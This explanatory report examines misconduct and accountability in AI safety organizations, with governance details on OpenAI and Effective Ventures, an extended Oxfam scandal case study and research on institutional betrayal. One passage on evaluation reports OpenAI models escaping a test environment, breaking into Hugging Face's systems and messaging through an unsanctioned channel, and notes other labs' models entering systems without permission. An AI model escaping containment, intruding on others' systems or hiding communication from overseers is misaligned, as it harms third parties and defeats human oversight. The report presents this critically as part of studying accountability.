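# Misconduct and trustworthiness in AI safety organizations

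## AI safety organizations and why their conduct bears on their work

AI safety is the effort to reduce risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as misuse by criminals and the loss of human control over AI systems. An AI safety organization is a nonprofit, company, funder or research group that states this as a main purpose. People in the field advise governments, test AI companies' products and tell the public how serious they think the risks are. Some of these organizations, or people who led or funded them, have been accused of misconduct, which here means abusing a position of power through harassment, retaliation, fraud or the concealment of any of these.

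Several kinds of organization work on AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic build AI systems and describe safety as part of their mission. Independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit, test what these systems can do, and government institutes in Britain and the United States run similar tests. Some research nonprofits, like the Alignment Research Center, study how to make AI follow human intentions, and others, like the Centre for the Governance of AI, study what governments should do about AI. A few philanthropic funders, chiefly Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), provide much of the money. Community organizations such as the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) run conferences and support local groups, and campaign groups press companies and regulators.

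Many AI safety organizations have roots in effective altruism (EA), a movement about fifteen years old that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or time. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), EA has no leader or spokesperson, and it grew steadily until the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. FTX belonged to the movement's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud. The Trump administration now attacks EA for making the dangers of AI one of its priorities. Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that it would be false to equate EA with AI safety and that global health has received much more of the movement's money for years. EA has ties to the AI companies, but people dispute how close they are. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was involved in EA's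 early days and now distances himself from it.

### Who answers to whom

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the company when the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and investors held the rest. The Foundation controls the company through special voting rights rather than its stake, and it appoints every company director and can replace any of them at any time. Staff therefore answer to executives, executives to the company's board, that board to the Foundation, and the Foundation to the attorneys general of California and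 Delaware, who negotiated the terms. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, and Delaware's attorney general secured two conditions to offset this. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, directors may not weigh stockholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions, and a Foundation committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI agreed to add a second such director within a year. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign coalition, criticized OpenAI for not yet having done so. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, to its board, and he will only observe on the company's board.

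Effective Ventures (EV) is harder to follow, partly because of its names. It started in 2011 as an umbrella for two young projects and was formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA); today's CEA is a later project that began inside it. Robinson's *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) lists eleven projects and three lone researchers that EV housed by November 2022. EV consists of two separate charities, one British and one American, which acted as fiscal sponsors, providing projects with legal status and administrative support. Neither had a chief executive before FTX collapsed, so each project's director reported directly to a volunteer board that oversaw a dozen other projects. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) explains that the British charity's existing trustees elect new ones. The Charity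 Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, oversees them. In November 2023, the trustees decided to make every project independent and wind EV down. CEA was the last project left. *Building sustainable momentum* (Zach and Oscar, 2026), by CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, reports 66 core staff and $21.8 million in operating costs for 2025; they hoped to leave EV by the middle of 2026. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is CEA?* now gives registration details for an American charity and two British companies under CEA's own name.

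A small nonprofit run by its founder has a much shorter chain of oversight. In American nonprofits, a board of a few directors usually hires the chief executive and can dismiss them. If the founder is the chief executive, sits on the board and recruited the other directors, an employee with a grievance against the founder has almost nobody inside the organization to take it to. The federal law against workplace harassment covers only employers with fifteen or more staff, though some state laws cover smaller ones. Funders and other organizations can do little beyond declining to renew a grant or to work with the nonprofit. When CEA objected to a hire at Manifund, a small grantmaking nonprofit, Robinson acknowledged that Manifund could make such decisions on its own. CEA responded by no longer offering Manifund a platform at events.

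### Taking their word

These chains of accountability matter more because outsiders often cannot check the work themselves. In a typical evaluation, a developer gives testers access to a model, sometimes before release and under a confidentiality agreement. The testers probe it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and they or the developer then publish a summary. Readers cannot rerun the test, because the version tested may never be released and the full method may be withheld to prevent misuse. Developers also influence whether testers get access at all. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's older safety policy provides for outside evaluations, while a newer one, written to satisfy California and EU law, provides only that the company "may solicit and obtain input".

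Events in the summer of 2026 showed how late the public can learn of a problem. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta models have also entered other organizations' systems without permission. By the coalition's account, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an unsanctioned channel since May, and in late June staff traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not have to be stopped. OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. The company has called the incident a potential warning shot, placed its investigation under the Foundation's safety committee and promised new safeguards. It is not publicly known whether the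 committee knew of the earlier warnings. The public learned from Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed.

Some forecasts are also hard to check. Anyone can check a prediction about next year's AI models next year, but a warning that some future system could escape human control has no such date, and if the worst version came true, there might be nobody left to check it. Forethought, a research group that EV housed until February 2025, studied how humanity might navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI. Readers can examine its assumptions and reasoning, but they cannot yet compare its conclusions with events.

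Readers of AI safety research rely on the people who did it, and how those people handle a subordinate's complaint or an embarrassing fact about themselves is some evidence of how they would handle an unwelcome test result. This evidence is often weak, since a harasser can write correct code and the soundness of an argument about AI risk doesn't depend on who makes it. It is stronger when the misconduct is concealment or retaliation, because both keep information from people who need it, much as a dishonest evaluator would. Misconduct can also make an organization lose staff, money and access, even if its research is good. Oversight capacity, the practical ability to find, report and correct dangerous conduct in AI development, depends on all three.

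### Trust, trustworthiness and kinds of claim

Trust is the willingness of others to rely on an organization, and trustworthiness is whether the organization deserves that reliance. An organization can easily have one without the other. FTX was widely trusted until the week it failed, and Robinson later wrote that "we, as a community, extended trust too easily and too fast". Efforts to repair one may not improve the other. Effective Ventures' risk management in 2025 included public relations consultants, who can improve trust, and a register of trustees' conflicts of interest, which can make the organization more trustworthy. Surveys of how people feel about EA, such as the one that Zach and Oscar cite to argue that its reputation has stabilized, measure only trust. Amy Spiller, head of investigations at the Charity Commission, connected the two when she said that people must be able to trust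 charities to take "swift and appropriate action" after serious incidents.

Judging whether an organization deserves trust requires distinguishing four kinds of claim, including allegations and admissions. An allegation is an accuser's claim. *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, for instance, alleges that a colleague circulated a document containing a sexualized description of the writer, who presents the account as her own experience and perspective. An admission is a concession by the accused. Replying for CEA, Robinson apologized to her and conceded that the organization had made "substantial mistakes". He explained that CEA had received the document as a confidential personnel complaint, which staff had handled too narrowly. He was admitting fault on CEA's behalf, not the colleague's.

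A finding is an investigator's conclusion. EV commissioned the law firm Mintz to examine its relationship with FTX, and Mintz found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud. A ruling is a decision by a court or regulator. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) into EV's British charity concluded that the trustees had acted diligently after FTX collapsed, but that the charity's process for identifying conflicts of interest had been weak. It found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over FTX money. Findings and rulings differ mostly in the powers and independence of the people who make them. The Commission used its legal powers several times to obtain documents from the trustees and third parties, while a law firm has no such powers and its client usually sets the questions.

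### Four possible obstacles to complaint

Complaints can't help if people are afraid to make them, and a bad response to a complaint can add a second harm, which researchers call institutional betrayal, to the original one. Four features of the AI safety world might make complaints hard to raise. These are hypotheses, and the cases may be evidence against them.

The small number of funders is the easiest of these factors to document. Effective Ventures' British charity depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its income. Open Philanthropy lists a single grant of $23.2 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in May 2024. EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism* puts CEA's total from that funder at over $34.7 million by August 2022, with nearly $14 million more from FTX's Future Fund. An employee who falls out with one organization may find that the same funder supports the next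 one they apply to. Concentration could also help, because a funder with that much leverage can insist on a proper investigation. Funding may soon become more concentrated. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile commentary, predicts that well over $100 billion in charitable money from AI companies' shares will become available and that much of it will pass through a small group of EA-aligned funders.

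When boards overlap, a complaint about one organization could go to friends or business partners of the people it concerns. Effective Ventures (EV) names three British trustees, one of whom works for Coefficient Giving, the main donor. EV asks trustees to disclose conflicts at every board meeting. When 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, left EV in 2025, its directors came from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Open Philanthropy, the funder Longview Philanthropy and the British government's AI institute, and included a former head of METR. Giving What We Can's *Centre for Effective Altruism* discloses that Giving What We Can, CEA and Longview, which has assessed and funded CEA, once belonged to the same umbrella body. None of this is misconduct, and people with relevant experience are scarce in a small field. But in a reply to *Should EVF consider appointing new board members?*, a person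 speaking for EV's American charity acknowledged that raising concerns with such a board "can be hard or scary".

Shared housing and social life would make complaining riskier, since the complainant could lose a home and friends along with a job. EV's accounts contain only hints of such arrangements. Its British charity ran an accommodation unit as well as offices and an event venue, and it shared its Oxford building with two university research institutes. Whether such closeness kept anyone from complaining has to be judged case by case.

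People who think humanity's survival is at stake may keep quiet about misconduct to protect the work, and managers who think so may forgive a productive colleague too much. CEA's leadership has been open about putting the mission ahead of the people around it. Readers responding to *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* quoted and disputed its statement, "I view the community as CEA's team, not its customers." The same belief about survival might equally push people to speak up, especially when the complaint concerns dangerous AI.

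### How the cases were chosen

Each case below had to have a documented complaint, a documented response and a visible aftermath. One case, the Oxfam scandal, comes from outside AI safety. Oxfam is a large aid charity with many donors, so a shortage of funders cannot fully explain any failures it shares with AI safety organizations.

Cases picked this way cannot show how common misconduct is. Nobody has a count of all complaints, let alone all incidents, and the available numbers measure other things. CEA's Community Health team, which receives complaints about conduct in EA, advised over 70 organizers of groups and projects in the year to June 2025, but that figure doesn't count complaints. The closest thing to a finding on prevalence covers only one charity, EV. The Charity Commission reported that EV's trustees investigated a past safeguarding incident involving a former trustee and found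 no wider pattern of similar incidents within the charity.

The conditions also bias the sample by excluding complaints that nobody dared to make and those that a competent manager settled quietly. EA's members argue about their institutions on a public forum, whereas a company can contractually bar its staff from speaking, so a longer paper trail in EA does not mean more wrongdoing there. Requiring a visible aftermath favors cases that did damage, which makes misconduct look more harmful to credibility than it may usually be. The cases can show how one of the four features contributed to a particular failure, but measuring how much it raises the odds of failure would require a matching set of organizations that had the same funders, boards and social ties but handled complaints well.

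## Oxfam's sexual exploitation scandal and its aftermath

Oxfam GB, the British member of the Oxfam confederation of about twenty aid charities, managed the program in Haiti where the scandal began. The earthquake of January 2010 killed more than 220,000 people there and left 1.5 million homeless. Oxfam GB raised $98 million for a three-year response, and by August 2010 its staff in Haiti had grown roughly sevenfold, to 550. Supplying water, latrines and paid work to people who had lost almost everything gave the staff a great deal of power over them.

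### Haiti and the internal investigation

Hind (2019), in *An alternative perspective to the regulator's inquiry report on Oxfam*, recounts early warnings described in the Charity Commission's findings. Andrew Hind ran the Commission until 2010 and thinks it later treated Oxfam unfairly. In June 2010, managers in Haiti learned that an international staff member was sexually harassing female colleagues. They gave him a final written warning and told head office in Oxford. They also knew of allegations that three international staff were paying for sex, but these apparently went no further than Haiti. The Commission concluded that Oxfam had missed chances to act. Hind replies that leaders in Oxford could not have acted on allegations nobody had passed on to them.

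Oxfam's leaders heard of the allegations in July 2011. According to *Written Evidence to International Development Select Committee*, which Oxfam GB later gave to British MPs, a senior employee reported that expatriate staff were regularly paying for sex in Oxfam housing in Port-au-Prince. Other allegations concerned harassment of staff, fraud and nepotism. Before investigators left for Haiti, another senior employee accused the country director, Roland van Hauwermeiren, of paying for sex at his Oxfam-funded residence. By Oxfam's account, he admitted it and offered to resign, and the charity agreed to "a phased and dignified exit" if he cooperated with the rest of the investigation. He left on August 24. In an open letter to Belgian media in 2018, van Hauwermeiren denied having paid for sex in Haiti.

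The investigators interviewed 40 witnesses. Oxfam dismissed four people, and three more resigned, including van Hauwermeiren. The grounds for dismissal included bullying and downloading pornography, and the human resources manager lost their job for failing to protect staff. Hind, citing the inquiry report, says the investigators substantiated the allegation that van Hauwermeiren and two others had paid for sex on Oxfam premises.

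Oxfam's investigators never established whether any of the women were minors. Their report said that no allegations about underage girls had been substantiated but that "it cannot be ruled out". Managers later told the Commission that several witnesses had confirmed the women were adults, but conceded that Oxfam could have "engaged with the women more thoroughly". In 2011 Oxfam also received an email, apparently from a 13-year-old girl, alleging that a charity "boss" had abused her and a 12-year-old friend. The chief executive wrote back for more information, but Oxfam did not go to the police. The Commission found that Oxfam should have tried harder to identify the sender and should have alerted the Haitian authorities. Hind answers that the email turned out to be fake, and that reporting it might have endangered any real girls because selling sex was illegal in Haiti. The second argument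 is stronger, since Oxfam did not know the email was fake when it decided whether to report it.

### What Oxfam told outsiders in 2011

Oxfam told its regulator, the Charity Commission, more than it told anyone else. On August 25 its legal team told the Commission that the charity had put nine staff through disciplinary procedures and dismissed some of them for misconduct that included "inappropriate sexual behaviour". The team also said there were no allegations or evidence of abuse of beneficiaries. Four days later the Commission replied that it had "no regulatory concerns". On September 5 Oxfam told the press that six staff had left after breaching its code of conduct, and described the breaches as bullying, abuse of power and bringing Oxfam into disrepute. It gave almost the same description to the Haitian government and to the Department for International Development (DFID), then Britain's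 aid ministry. Oxfam did not mention sex in any of these three accounts. It later told MPs that lawyers had advised it not to give specifics.

The assurance about beneficiaries depended on the definition of "beneficiary". Hind explains that Oxfam meant people who received its aid directly, whereas the Commission meant everyone in Haiti affected by the earthquake. Oxfam also left out that its investigators could not rule out the involvement of minors, which a regulator would have wanted to know under either definition. Oxfam's trustees did know this, because every member of the board had received the investigation report by mid-October 2011.

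In 2019 the Charity Commission found that Oxfam's reports to donors and to the Commission had been "not as full and frank" as they should have been, partly because the charity wanted to protect its reputation and its relationships with donors. The Commission found no record of a cover-up. Caroline Thomson, who became Oxfam GB's chair in 2017, accepted that the charity "should have been fuller and franker". The Commission had some responsibility too. Purkis and Kennedy, in *Rough Justice*, point out that Oxfam had told the Commission about dismissals for sexual misconduct and invited it to ask for more detail, but the Commission did not ask.

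The Commission's finding suggests that even a charity with many donors can worry about losing them. British government contracts brought in only about 8 percent of Oxfam's income in 2016.

### The exposure and the inquiry report

In late 2017, after press reports about safeguarding at Oxfam, the Charity Commission looked into how the charity protected people from abuse. In its *Oxfam case report* that December, the Commission credited Oxfam with "a strong policy framework" and a dedicated safeguarding unit. Two months later *The Times* obtained Oxfam's internal report on Haiti and put the story on its front page, then ran further front-page stories daily for more than a week. The Commission opened a statutory inquiry, its most serious kind of investigation, on February 12, 2018. The deputy chief executive, Penny Lawrence, resigned almost at once. Mark Goldring, the chief executive, announced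 his departure later that year, although he had joined Oxfam GB's leadership only in 2013.

The inquiry lasted sixteen months and drew on more than 7,000 items of evidence. One of its main findings was that Oxfam appeared to have treated senior staff in Haiti more leniently than junior staff. Edwards (2019), in *Oxfam*, reports the Commission's explanation that the charity let van Hauwermeiren resign without formal disciplinary proceedings to avoid disrupting the program and damaging its reputation. More junior staff accused of similar misconduct lost their jobs. Oxfam's managers at the time did not accept that the cases were similar.

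Hind defends the decision to let the director resign. In 2011 Oxfam's code banned sex with children and paid sex with beneficiaries, and its policy prohibited paying for sex wherever prostitution was illegal. Managers in Oxford concluded that in Haiti it was illegal to sell sex but legal to buy it, and they doubted that the director had broken the code. They also needed his cooperation to remove the others, some of whom faced allegations of bullying and harassment that did not apply to him. These are real reasons, and the Commission did not explain precisely what was wrong with the personnel advice. But the need for his cooperation is a better explanation for postponing a disciplinary hearing than for never holding one. Thomson acknowledged that the charity's current rules would not permit such a resignation without a fuller investigation. The code that Oxfam adopted in October 2017, before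 the scandal became public, forbids staff to exchange money for sex anywhere.

The Commission also found that Oxfam GB's resources for safeguarding, the British term for protecting people from abuse by an organization's staff, did not match the risks between 2015 and 2017, and that as late as 2017 Oxfam had not delivered increases it had promised. Oxfam had hired its first dedicated safeguarding coordinator in March 2011, four months before the allegations reached Oxford. By January 2016 it had the equivalent of three and a half full-time safeguarding staff, while its programs reached about 11 million people a year in over 50 countries. According to Civil Society's *Charity Commission publishes highly critical report about culture and safeguarding at Oxfam* (2019), the overstretched team could do little to prevent abuse. Record keeping was poor, and trustees had no reliable way to spot badly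 handled cases.

The Commission judged that some of these failings amounted to mismanagement. It issued an official warning and ordered the trustees to produce a reform plan, but did not ban any current or former trustee. Oxfam accepted the findings. Its former leaders, including Goldring and Barbara Stocking, who was chief executive in 2011, apologized through a law firm. They admitted that their efforts "in 2011 and subsequently were insufficient", but stressed that they had investigated immediately.

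Andrew Purkis, who had reviewed Oxfam's governance as a consultant, called the Commission's investigation more of a prosecution than an objective inquiry. He noted that the Commission had its own reputation to defend after its inaction in 2011, and that its head of investigations had said publicly that staff were "very angry and cross" before the work was done. He also thought the Commission's leaders went beyond the report in the media, especially in claiming that Oxfam had a culture of tolerating poor behavior. He and Hind make a good case that some of the public language went too far. Their criticism weakens the findings on disclosure and safeguarding staff much less, because Oxfam's own letters and staffing figures support those findings.

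### Donors, income and government funding

BBC News' *Oxfam Haiti scandal* reports that Goldring told MPs about 7,000 people had stopped making regular donations within two weeks of the story, and that the charity had received 26 further claims of sexual misconduct since it broke. By June 2018 Oxfam had lost one in ten of its regular donors, and it introduced £16 million of cost cuts that included jobs and aid programs. Civil Society's *Haiti scandal had a bigger impact on Oxfam's regular givers* (2018) quotes the charity's director of fundraising, who said that staff had "wrongly assumed" in March that everyone likely to leave had already done so. In six months Oxfam lost as many regular donors as it would normally lose in a year.

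Total income is harder to interpret. It reached a record £427 million in the year to March 2018, because that year ended only weeks after the exposure. Regular giving then fell from £52.2 million to £47 million, according to Civil Society, but unusually high income from bequests offset much of the loss. In 2019/20, total income fell by £67 million to £367.4 million, and regular giving fell to £44.3 million. Oxfam GB's *Oxfam helped over 11 million people despite challenging financial year* puts the fall in total income at £30 million excluding bequests and attributes it to several causes, including weak trading in the charity's shops. Brexit also made it harder to bid for EU money. The scandal plainly cost Oxfam millions of pounds a year in regular giving, but nobody can say how much of the later decline it caused.

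In February 2018 Oxfam agreed to stop bidding for new British government funding until the Department for International Development was satisfied with its standards. The government let Oxfam apply again in March 2021 but halted new funding the following month, after allegations of sexual exploitation and bullying by Oxfam staff in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Oxfam had already suspended two employees there while outside investigators examined the claims.

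These figures reflect damage from both the misconduct and Oxfam's limited disclosure of it, since donors learned of both in the same week. The misconduct harmed women and possibly girls in Haiti, as well as employees whom colleagues bullied or harassed. Most of that harm happened before Oxfam's head office knew of it, and better disclosure could not have undone it.

Oxfam's incomplete disclosure caused further harm. The regulator had less reason to press Oxfam about possible minors in 2011, when investigators could still have looked for the women and asked their ages. Donors kept giving without information that might have led them to stop or to demand better safeguarding. The omissions also made the eventual news coverage worse for Oxfam, because newspapers could report both the sexual exploitation and that the charity had described it as bullying. If Oxfam had been frank in 2011, it would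 probably have lost some donors, but it could have pointed to an investigation that took weeks and to seven departures. By 2018 that prompt response did little to defend Oxfam, and people who had not run the charity in 2011 had to answer for its conduct that year.

### Repairs under supervision

Oxfam International, which coordinates the Oxfam confederation, appointed a nine-person independent commission to examine every member organization. In June 2019 the commission reported that Oxfam had put its program goals ahead of its duty to do no harm, and that many staff worked in "toxic or unsupportive environments". The first finding supports the idea that people in mission-driven organizations may overlook misconduct to protect the work, which would be an obstacle to complaints. However, the commission examined much more than the events in Haiti, and it also blamed the confederation's complicated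 structure.

Oxfam GB tripled its safeguarding funding and hired a safeguarding director with direct access to the chief executive and the chair. It also made training mandatory and arranged an independent complaints hotline. The Charity Commission's *Charity inquiry follow-up* (2021) describes how the regulator checked Oxfam's progress on the 100 actions it had committed to. GCPS Consulting, an outside assessor that Oxfam appointed with the Commission's approval, reviewed nearly 3,500 documents and interviewed staff. It judged that Oxfam had completed 69 of the actions, made serious efforts on another 25 that needed more work, and only partly met four. It did not assess the other two because they required changes to a code that belonged to the whole confederation.

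GCPS also found three recent cases that Oxfam should have reported to the Commission but had not. Oxfam attributed this to human error during a change of procedures, and the Commission accepted the explanation. Oxfam agreed to an annual outside audit of its reporting. Such an audit addresses the 2011 failure more directly than training does, because it checks whether Oxfam reports serious cases to the regulator. The Commission ended its special supervision on February 25, 2021.

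Aid agencies also tried to stop people who had committed abuse from moving between employers. Three of the people who left Oxfam over Haiti had reportedly found work at other agencies. The inquiry found that Oxfam had taken reasonable steps to prevent this, but that in two cases the new employer had relied on personal references from serving or former Oxfam staff, and in the third it had not asked for a reference. Under the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme, which agencies set up after the scandal, participating employers ask a candidate's previous employers about sexual misconduct. This addresses the problem in the three cases, but only where the new employer takes part.

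### The dispute over Halima Begum

Halima Begum became chief executive of Oxfam GB in December 2023 and left two years later after staff accused her of bullying. Almost 70 employees had signed a letter asking the trustees to investigate her, according to *Oxfam chief OUSTED amid bullying claims and creating 'climate of fear'* (Parkin, 2025). On November 17, 2025, Oxfam appointed Howlett Brown, a workplace investigations firm, which took testimony from 32 current and former staff. Oxfam has not published the firm's report. The charity said the review had found "substantive and very serious concerns" about Begum's conduct, decision-making and leadership style, and that these were "consistent and systemic". Begum called the staff complaints "false, prejudiced and malicious". She said Oxfam had neither shown her the findings nor let her respond to them.

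Begum said that her own complaint came first. *Ousted Oxfam CEO lambastes charity for 'brutal' dismissal* (Birkwood, 2026) describes a statement in which she alleged that the chair, Charles Gurassa, behaved in a sexist way toward her and a junior colleague in September 2025. She alleged that he criticized her at her appraisal after she objected, and that he compared taking her to a meeting with taking a child to work. Gurassa's spokesperson called the allegations "completely spurious" and said that Begum had withdrawn from an independent review of them, after which Oxfam judged that the allegations lacked sufficient evidence. Begum said that she lost confidence in the review because the investigator asked what responsibility she bore for the board's conduct toward her.

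Oxfam and Begum also disagree about how the chair, Gurassa, left. He stepped down on November 27, and Oxfam said he had completed his term. Begum replied that the board had extended his term to November 2026, and that he left a day after she met the Charity Commission to discuss her concerns. Oxfam answered that he had agreed to an extra year and then changed his mind, and that he had taken no part in board discussions of her grievance since October 30. Begum also alleged that the board had offered her more than £130,000 to drop her complaint and leave. Oxfam did not respond when Birkwood asked whether it had discussed a settlement.

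In February 2026 Begum told Birkwood that she had filed an employment tribunal claim for constructive dismissal and victimization. Constructive dismissal means that an employer's conduct forced an employee to resign, and victimization is the British legal term for retaliation against someone who complains of discrimination. Some of the board had also objected to her treatment, which one trustee, Balwant Singh, called "brutal" in Civil Society's *Trustee criticises ‘brutal’ dismissal of Oxfam chief* (2025).

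Oxfam's board also commissioned a review of its own conduct. The employment lawyer Rebecca Tuck concluded that the trustees responsible had acted in good faith and within their powers. The board reported her conclusion in Oxfam GB's *Statement from the Board of Trustees* and expressed "huge regret" that the events had played out in public, but it withheld the full review because of continuing legal proceedings. Tuck's remit did not cover the trustees' decision that they had lost confidence in Begum. In July 2026 Civil Society's *Trustees acted ‘in good faith’ over CEO’s departure, Oxfam-commissioned review finds* (2026) reported that the Charity Commission was considering the dispute as part of a case it had opened over Oxfam's restructuring in 2025. The Commission had said in February that it had made no findings.

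This is mostly a different kind of failure from Haiti. Nobody has accused Begum or Gurassa of exploiting people who depended on aid, and the allegations in Congo were much closer to those in Haiti. Oxfam also handled senior people differently. In 2011 it spared its country director a formal process, but in 2025 it brought in outsiders to examine complaints against both its chief executive and its chair, and reported the matter to the regulator while the dispute was still going on. If Howlett Brown's conclusions are right, though, the bullying would be a return of the toxic working environment that the independent commission described in 2019.

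The case resembles 2011 more closely in what outsiders can check, because Oxfam has again kept the full reports and released short summaries. It has better reasons for confidentiality now, including ongoing litigation and the privacy of staff who gave evidence, and the reports may contain nothing embarrassing. But the 2011 summary left out the most important facts, which outsiders learned only through a leak. If Begum's account is correct, the board also retaliated against someone who had complained about its chair, which would be misconduct that the reforms after Haiti were not mainly designed to prevent. An employment tribunal can examine why she lost her job, which Oxfam excluded from Tuck's review.

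## What research finds about charity scandals and workplace remedies

Oxfam is one unusually large charity, so its history cannot show whether charities have more misconduct than other employers or which remedies reduce it. Little research compares the sectors. Hodgins, Pursell and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of bullying and harassment in nonprofit and voluntary organizations*, started with 671 papers and reviewed 18. About 15 percent of workers in general face bullying, and the 18 papers suggest that it is at least as common in nonprofits. Sexual harassment appeared to be a serious problem in fundraising. A scoping review maps existing studies rather than combining them into one estimate, so this one can't show how much worse nonprofits might be, though it does undercut the assumption that they are better.

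### Why people with good aims do wrong

People who work for a good cause may find it harder to see wrongdoing around them. De Bruin Cardoso (2025), a researcher at the Rotterdam School of Management, calls this the NGO halo effect, in which staff and volunteers glorify their organization's mission, people or values until they develop moral blind spots. Glorifying the mission leads them to excuse wrongs that serve the cause, such as skirting regulations to deliver aid faster (moral justification). Glorifying each other leads them to assume that their colleagues are good and see little need to check on them (moral naivety). Glorifying the organization's values leads them to put its principles above the law or other people's norms (moral superiority). De Bruin Cardoso's example of superiority is Women on Waves, which offers abortions to women from countries where abortion is illegal. Many people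 would not call that misconduct, so the theory depends heavily on who decides what counts as unethical.

The main evidence comes from *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023), a study based on interviews with 34 NGO staff and volunteers, who described 151 cases of unethical behavior of 17 types. The researchers linked 92 percent of the cases to the halo effect, through naivety (45 percent), superiority (25 percent) and justification (22 percent). That total is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers began with these three categories and sorted cases into them, and naivety could cover almost any case in which managers failed to supervise someone. The study had no comparison group of ordinary companies, where staff also trust their colleagues too much.

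Justification was about half as common as naivety. We would expect it to be the most common category if people tolerated misconduct mainly because they believed in a vital mission. Robinson's remark that the EA community trusted people too easily also points to naivety.

De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein (2025), in *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, developed a questionnaire based on the theory. According to a summary from ERNOP, a European network of philanthropy researchers, two studies with 804 participants found that a stronger halo was associated with more unethical behavior. This is a correlation, and causation could run the other way if people idealize an organization partly to cope with unethical behavior they have seen there.

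Moral licensing is a separate idea that makes a similar prediction. It holds that people who have done good feel entitled to do something bad afterward. Unlike people affected by the halo, they recognize the wrong but think their earlier good deeds excuse it. Psychologists have tested licensing mostly in short laboratory experiments, with mixed results. Those experiments usually involve minor acts, such as cheating for small sums, so they reveal little about whether years of charity work could make someone feel entitled to harass a subordinate.

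Research on sexual harassment puts more emphasis on the organization than on the harasser's self-image. *Sexual harassment at work* (Corbett, Warner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, the strongest predictor of harassment is organizational climate, meaning how far an organization tolerates it. Harassment is also more common in steeply hierarchical workplaces and in male-dominated ones. The climate finding needs some caution, because surveys often ask the same people about climate and harassment, and people who have been harassed have good reason to say their workplace tolerates it. An experiment described in the paper avoids this problem but measured only attitudes. People who read a leader's statement treating harassment as serious were more likely to consider it an important problem than people who read a statement playing it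 down.

In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) write that a 2018 US National Academies of Sciences report on harassment in academic science found that women in universities rarely file grievances because they distrust the procedures and fear retaliation. Dobbin and Kalev add that only the military has higher rates of harassment than academia. Universities may be a better comparison for AI safety research groups than large companies, since junior researchers in both depend on a few senior people for references and future work.

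Organizational climate may affect accidents too. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI development with disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, in which people inside the organizations knew of the hazards beforehand. They blame conditions such as constant rush, concealment of risk and cultures of "no bad news", which they think are widespread in information technology. Their recommendations include senior safety staff and rewards for habitual critics. They are also hostile to much of the AI safety field, rejecting its concern with existential risk, which they connect to effective altruism, and arguing that it ignores what safety researchers already know about organizations. Their argument is conceptual, and they measure no effects. But a "no bad news" culture, if it is as common as they think, would suppress both harassment complaints and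 unwelcome test results.

### The harm that a bad response adds

Researchers use the term "institutional betrayal" for any harm that an institution does, deliberately or through negligence, to people who depend on it. This includes failing to prevent abuse as well as responding badly to a complaint. The psychologist Jennifer Freyd introduced the term, and *Dangerous Safe Havens* (Smith and Freyd, 2013) was the first attempt to measure it. The study surveyed 345 women at an American university, of whom 233 reported at least one unwanted sexual experience. Among those 233, 46 percent also reported some form of institutional betrayal, most often by the university or by a fraternity or sorority. The most common form was an environment in which such experiences seemed like no big deal. About 9 percent said the institution had made reporting difficult, a similar share said it had covered up what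 happened, and 2 percent said it had punished them.

The study's statistics support a narrower claim than the one it is often cited for, that betrayal makes trauma worse. Betrayal did not predict symptoms by itself once Smith and Freyd accounted for the unwanted experiences. They then tested whether symptoms rose more steeply with additional unwanted experiences among women who reported more betrayal. They report this pattern for four kinds of symptom, but in their table it is statistically significant for only two, anxiety and symptoms specific to sexual trauma. For the sexual trauma symptoms, the full model explained 17 percent of the variation between women. Judging by their correlation with those symptoms, the unwanted experiences alone would explain about 14 percent, which leaves little for betrayal to explain. However, few women reported more than one or two forms of betrayal, so the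 survey would have had trouble detecting the effect of severe cases.

Smidt, Adams-Clark and Freyd (2023), in *Institutional courage buffers against institutional betrayal, protects employee health*, studied 805 full-time American employees recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 317 reported sexual harassment at work in the past year, and nearly 55 percent of the 317 had also experienced institutional betrayal. People who reported more forms of betrayal tended to be less satisfied with their jobs (a correlation of -0.36, where 0 means no relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one), less committed to their employer (-0.34) and more inclined to leave within a year (0.31).

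Smidt and colleagues also asked about good responses, such as accountability, openness and support for the person harmed, which they call institutional courage. Courage correlated with higher job satisfaction about as strongly as betrayal correlated with lower satisfaction. Among people who reported a lot of betrayal, those who also reported a lot of courage were more satisfied than those who did not, although this buffering explained only about two additional percentage points of the variation in satisfaction. Betrayal had no correlation with trust in management, which is puzzling because the theory holds that betrayal does damage by breaking trust.

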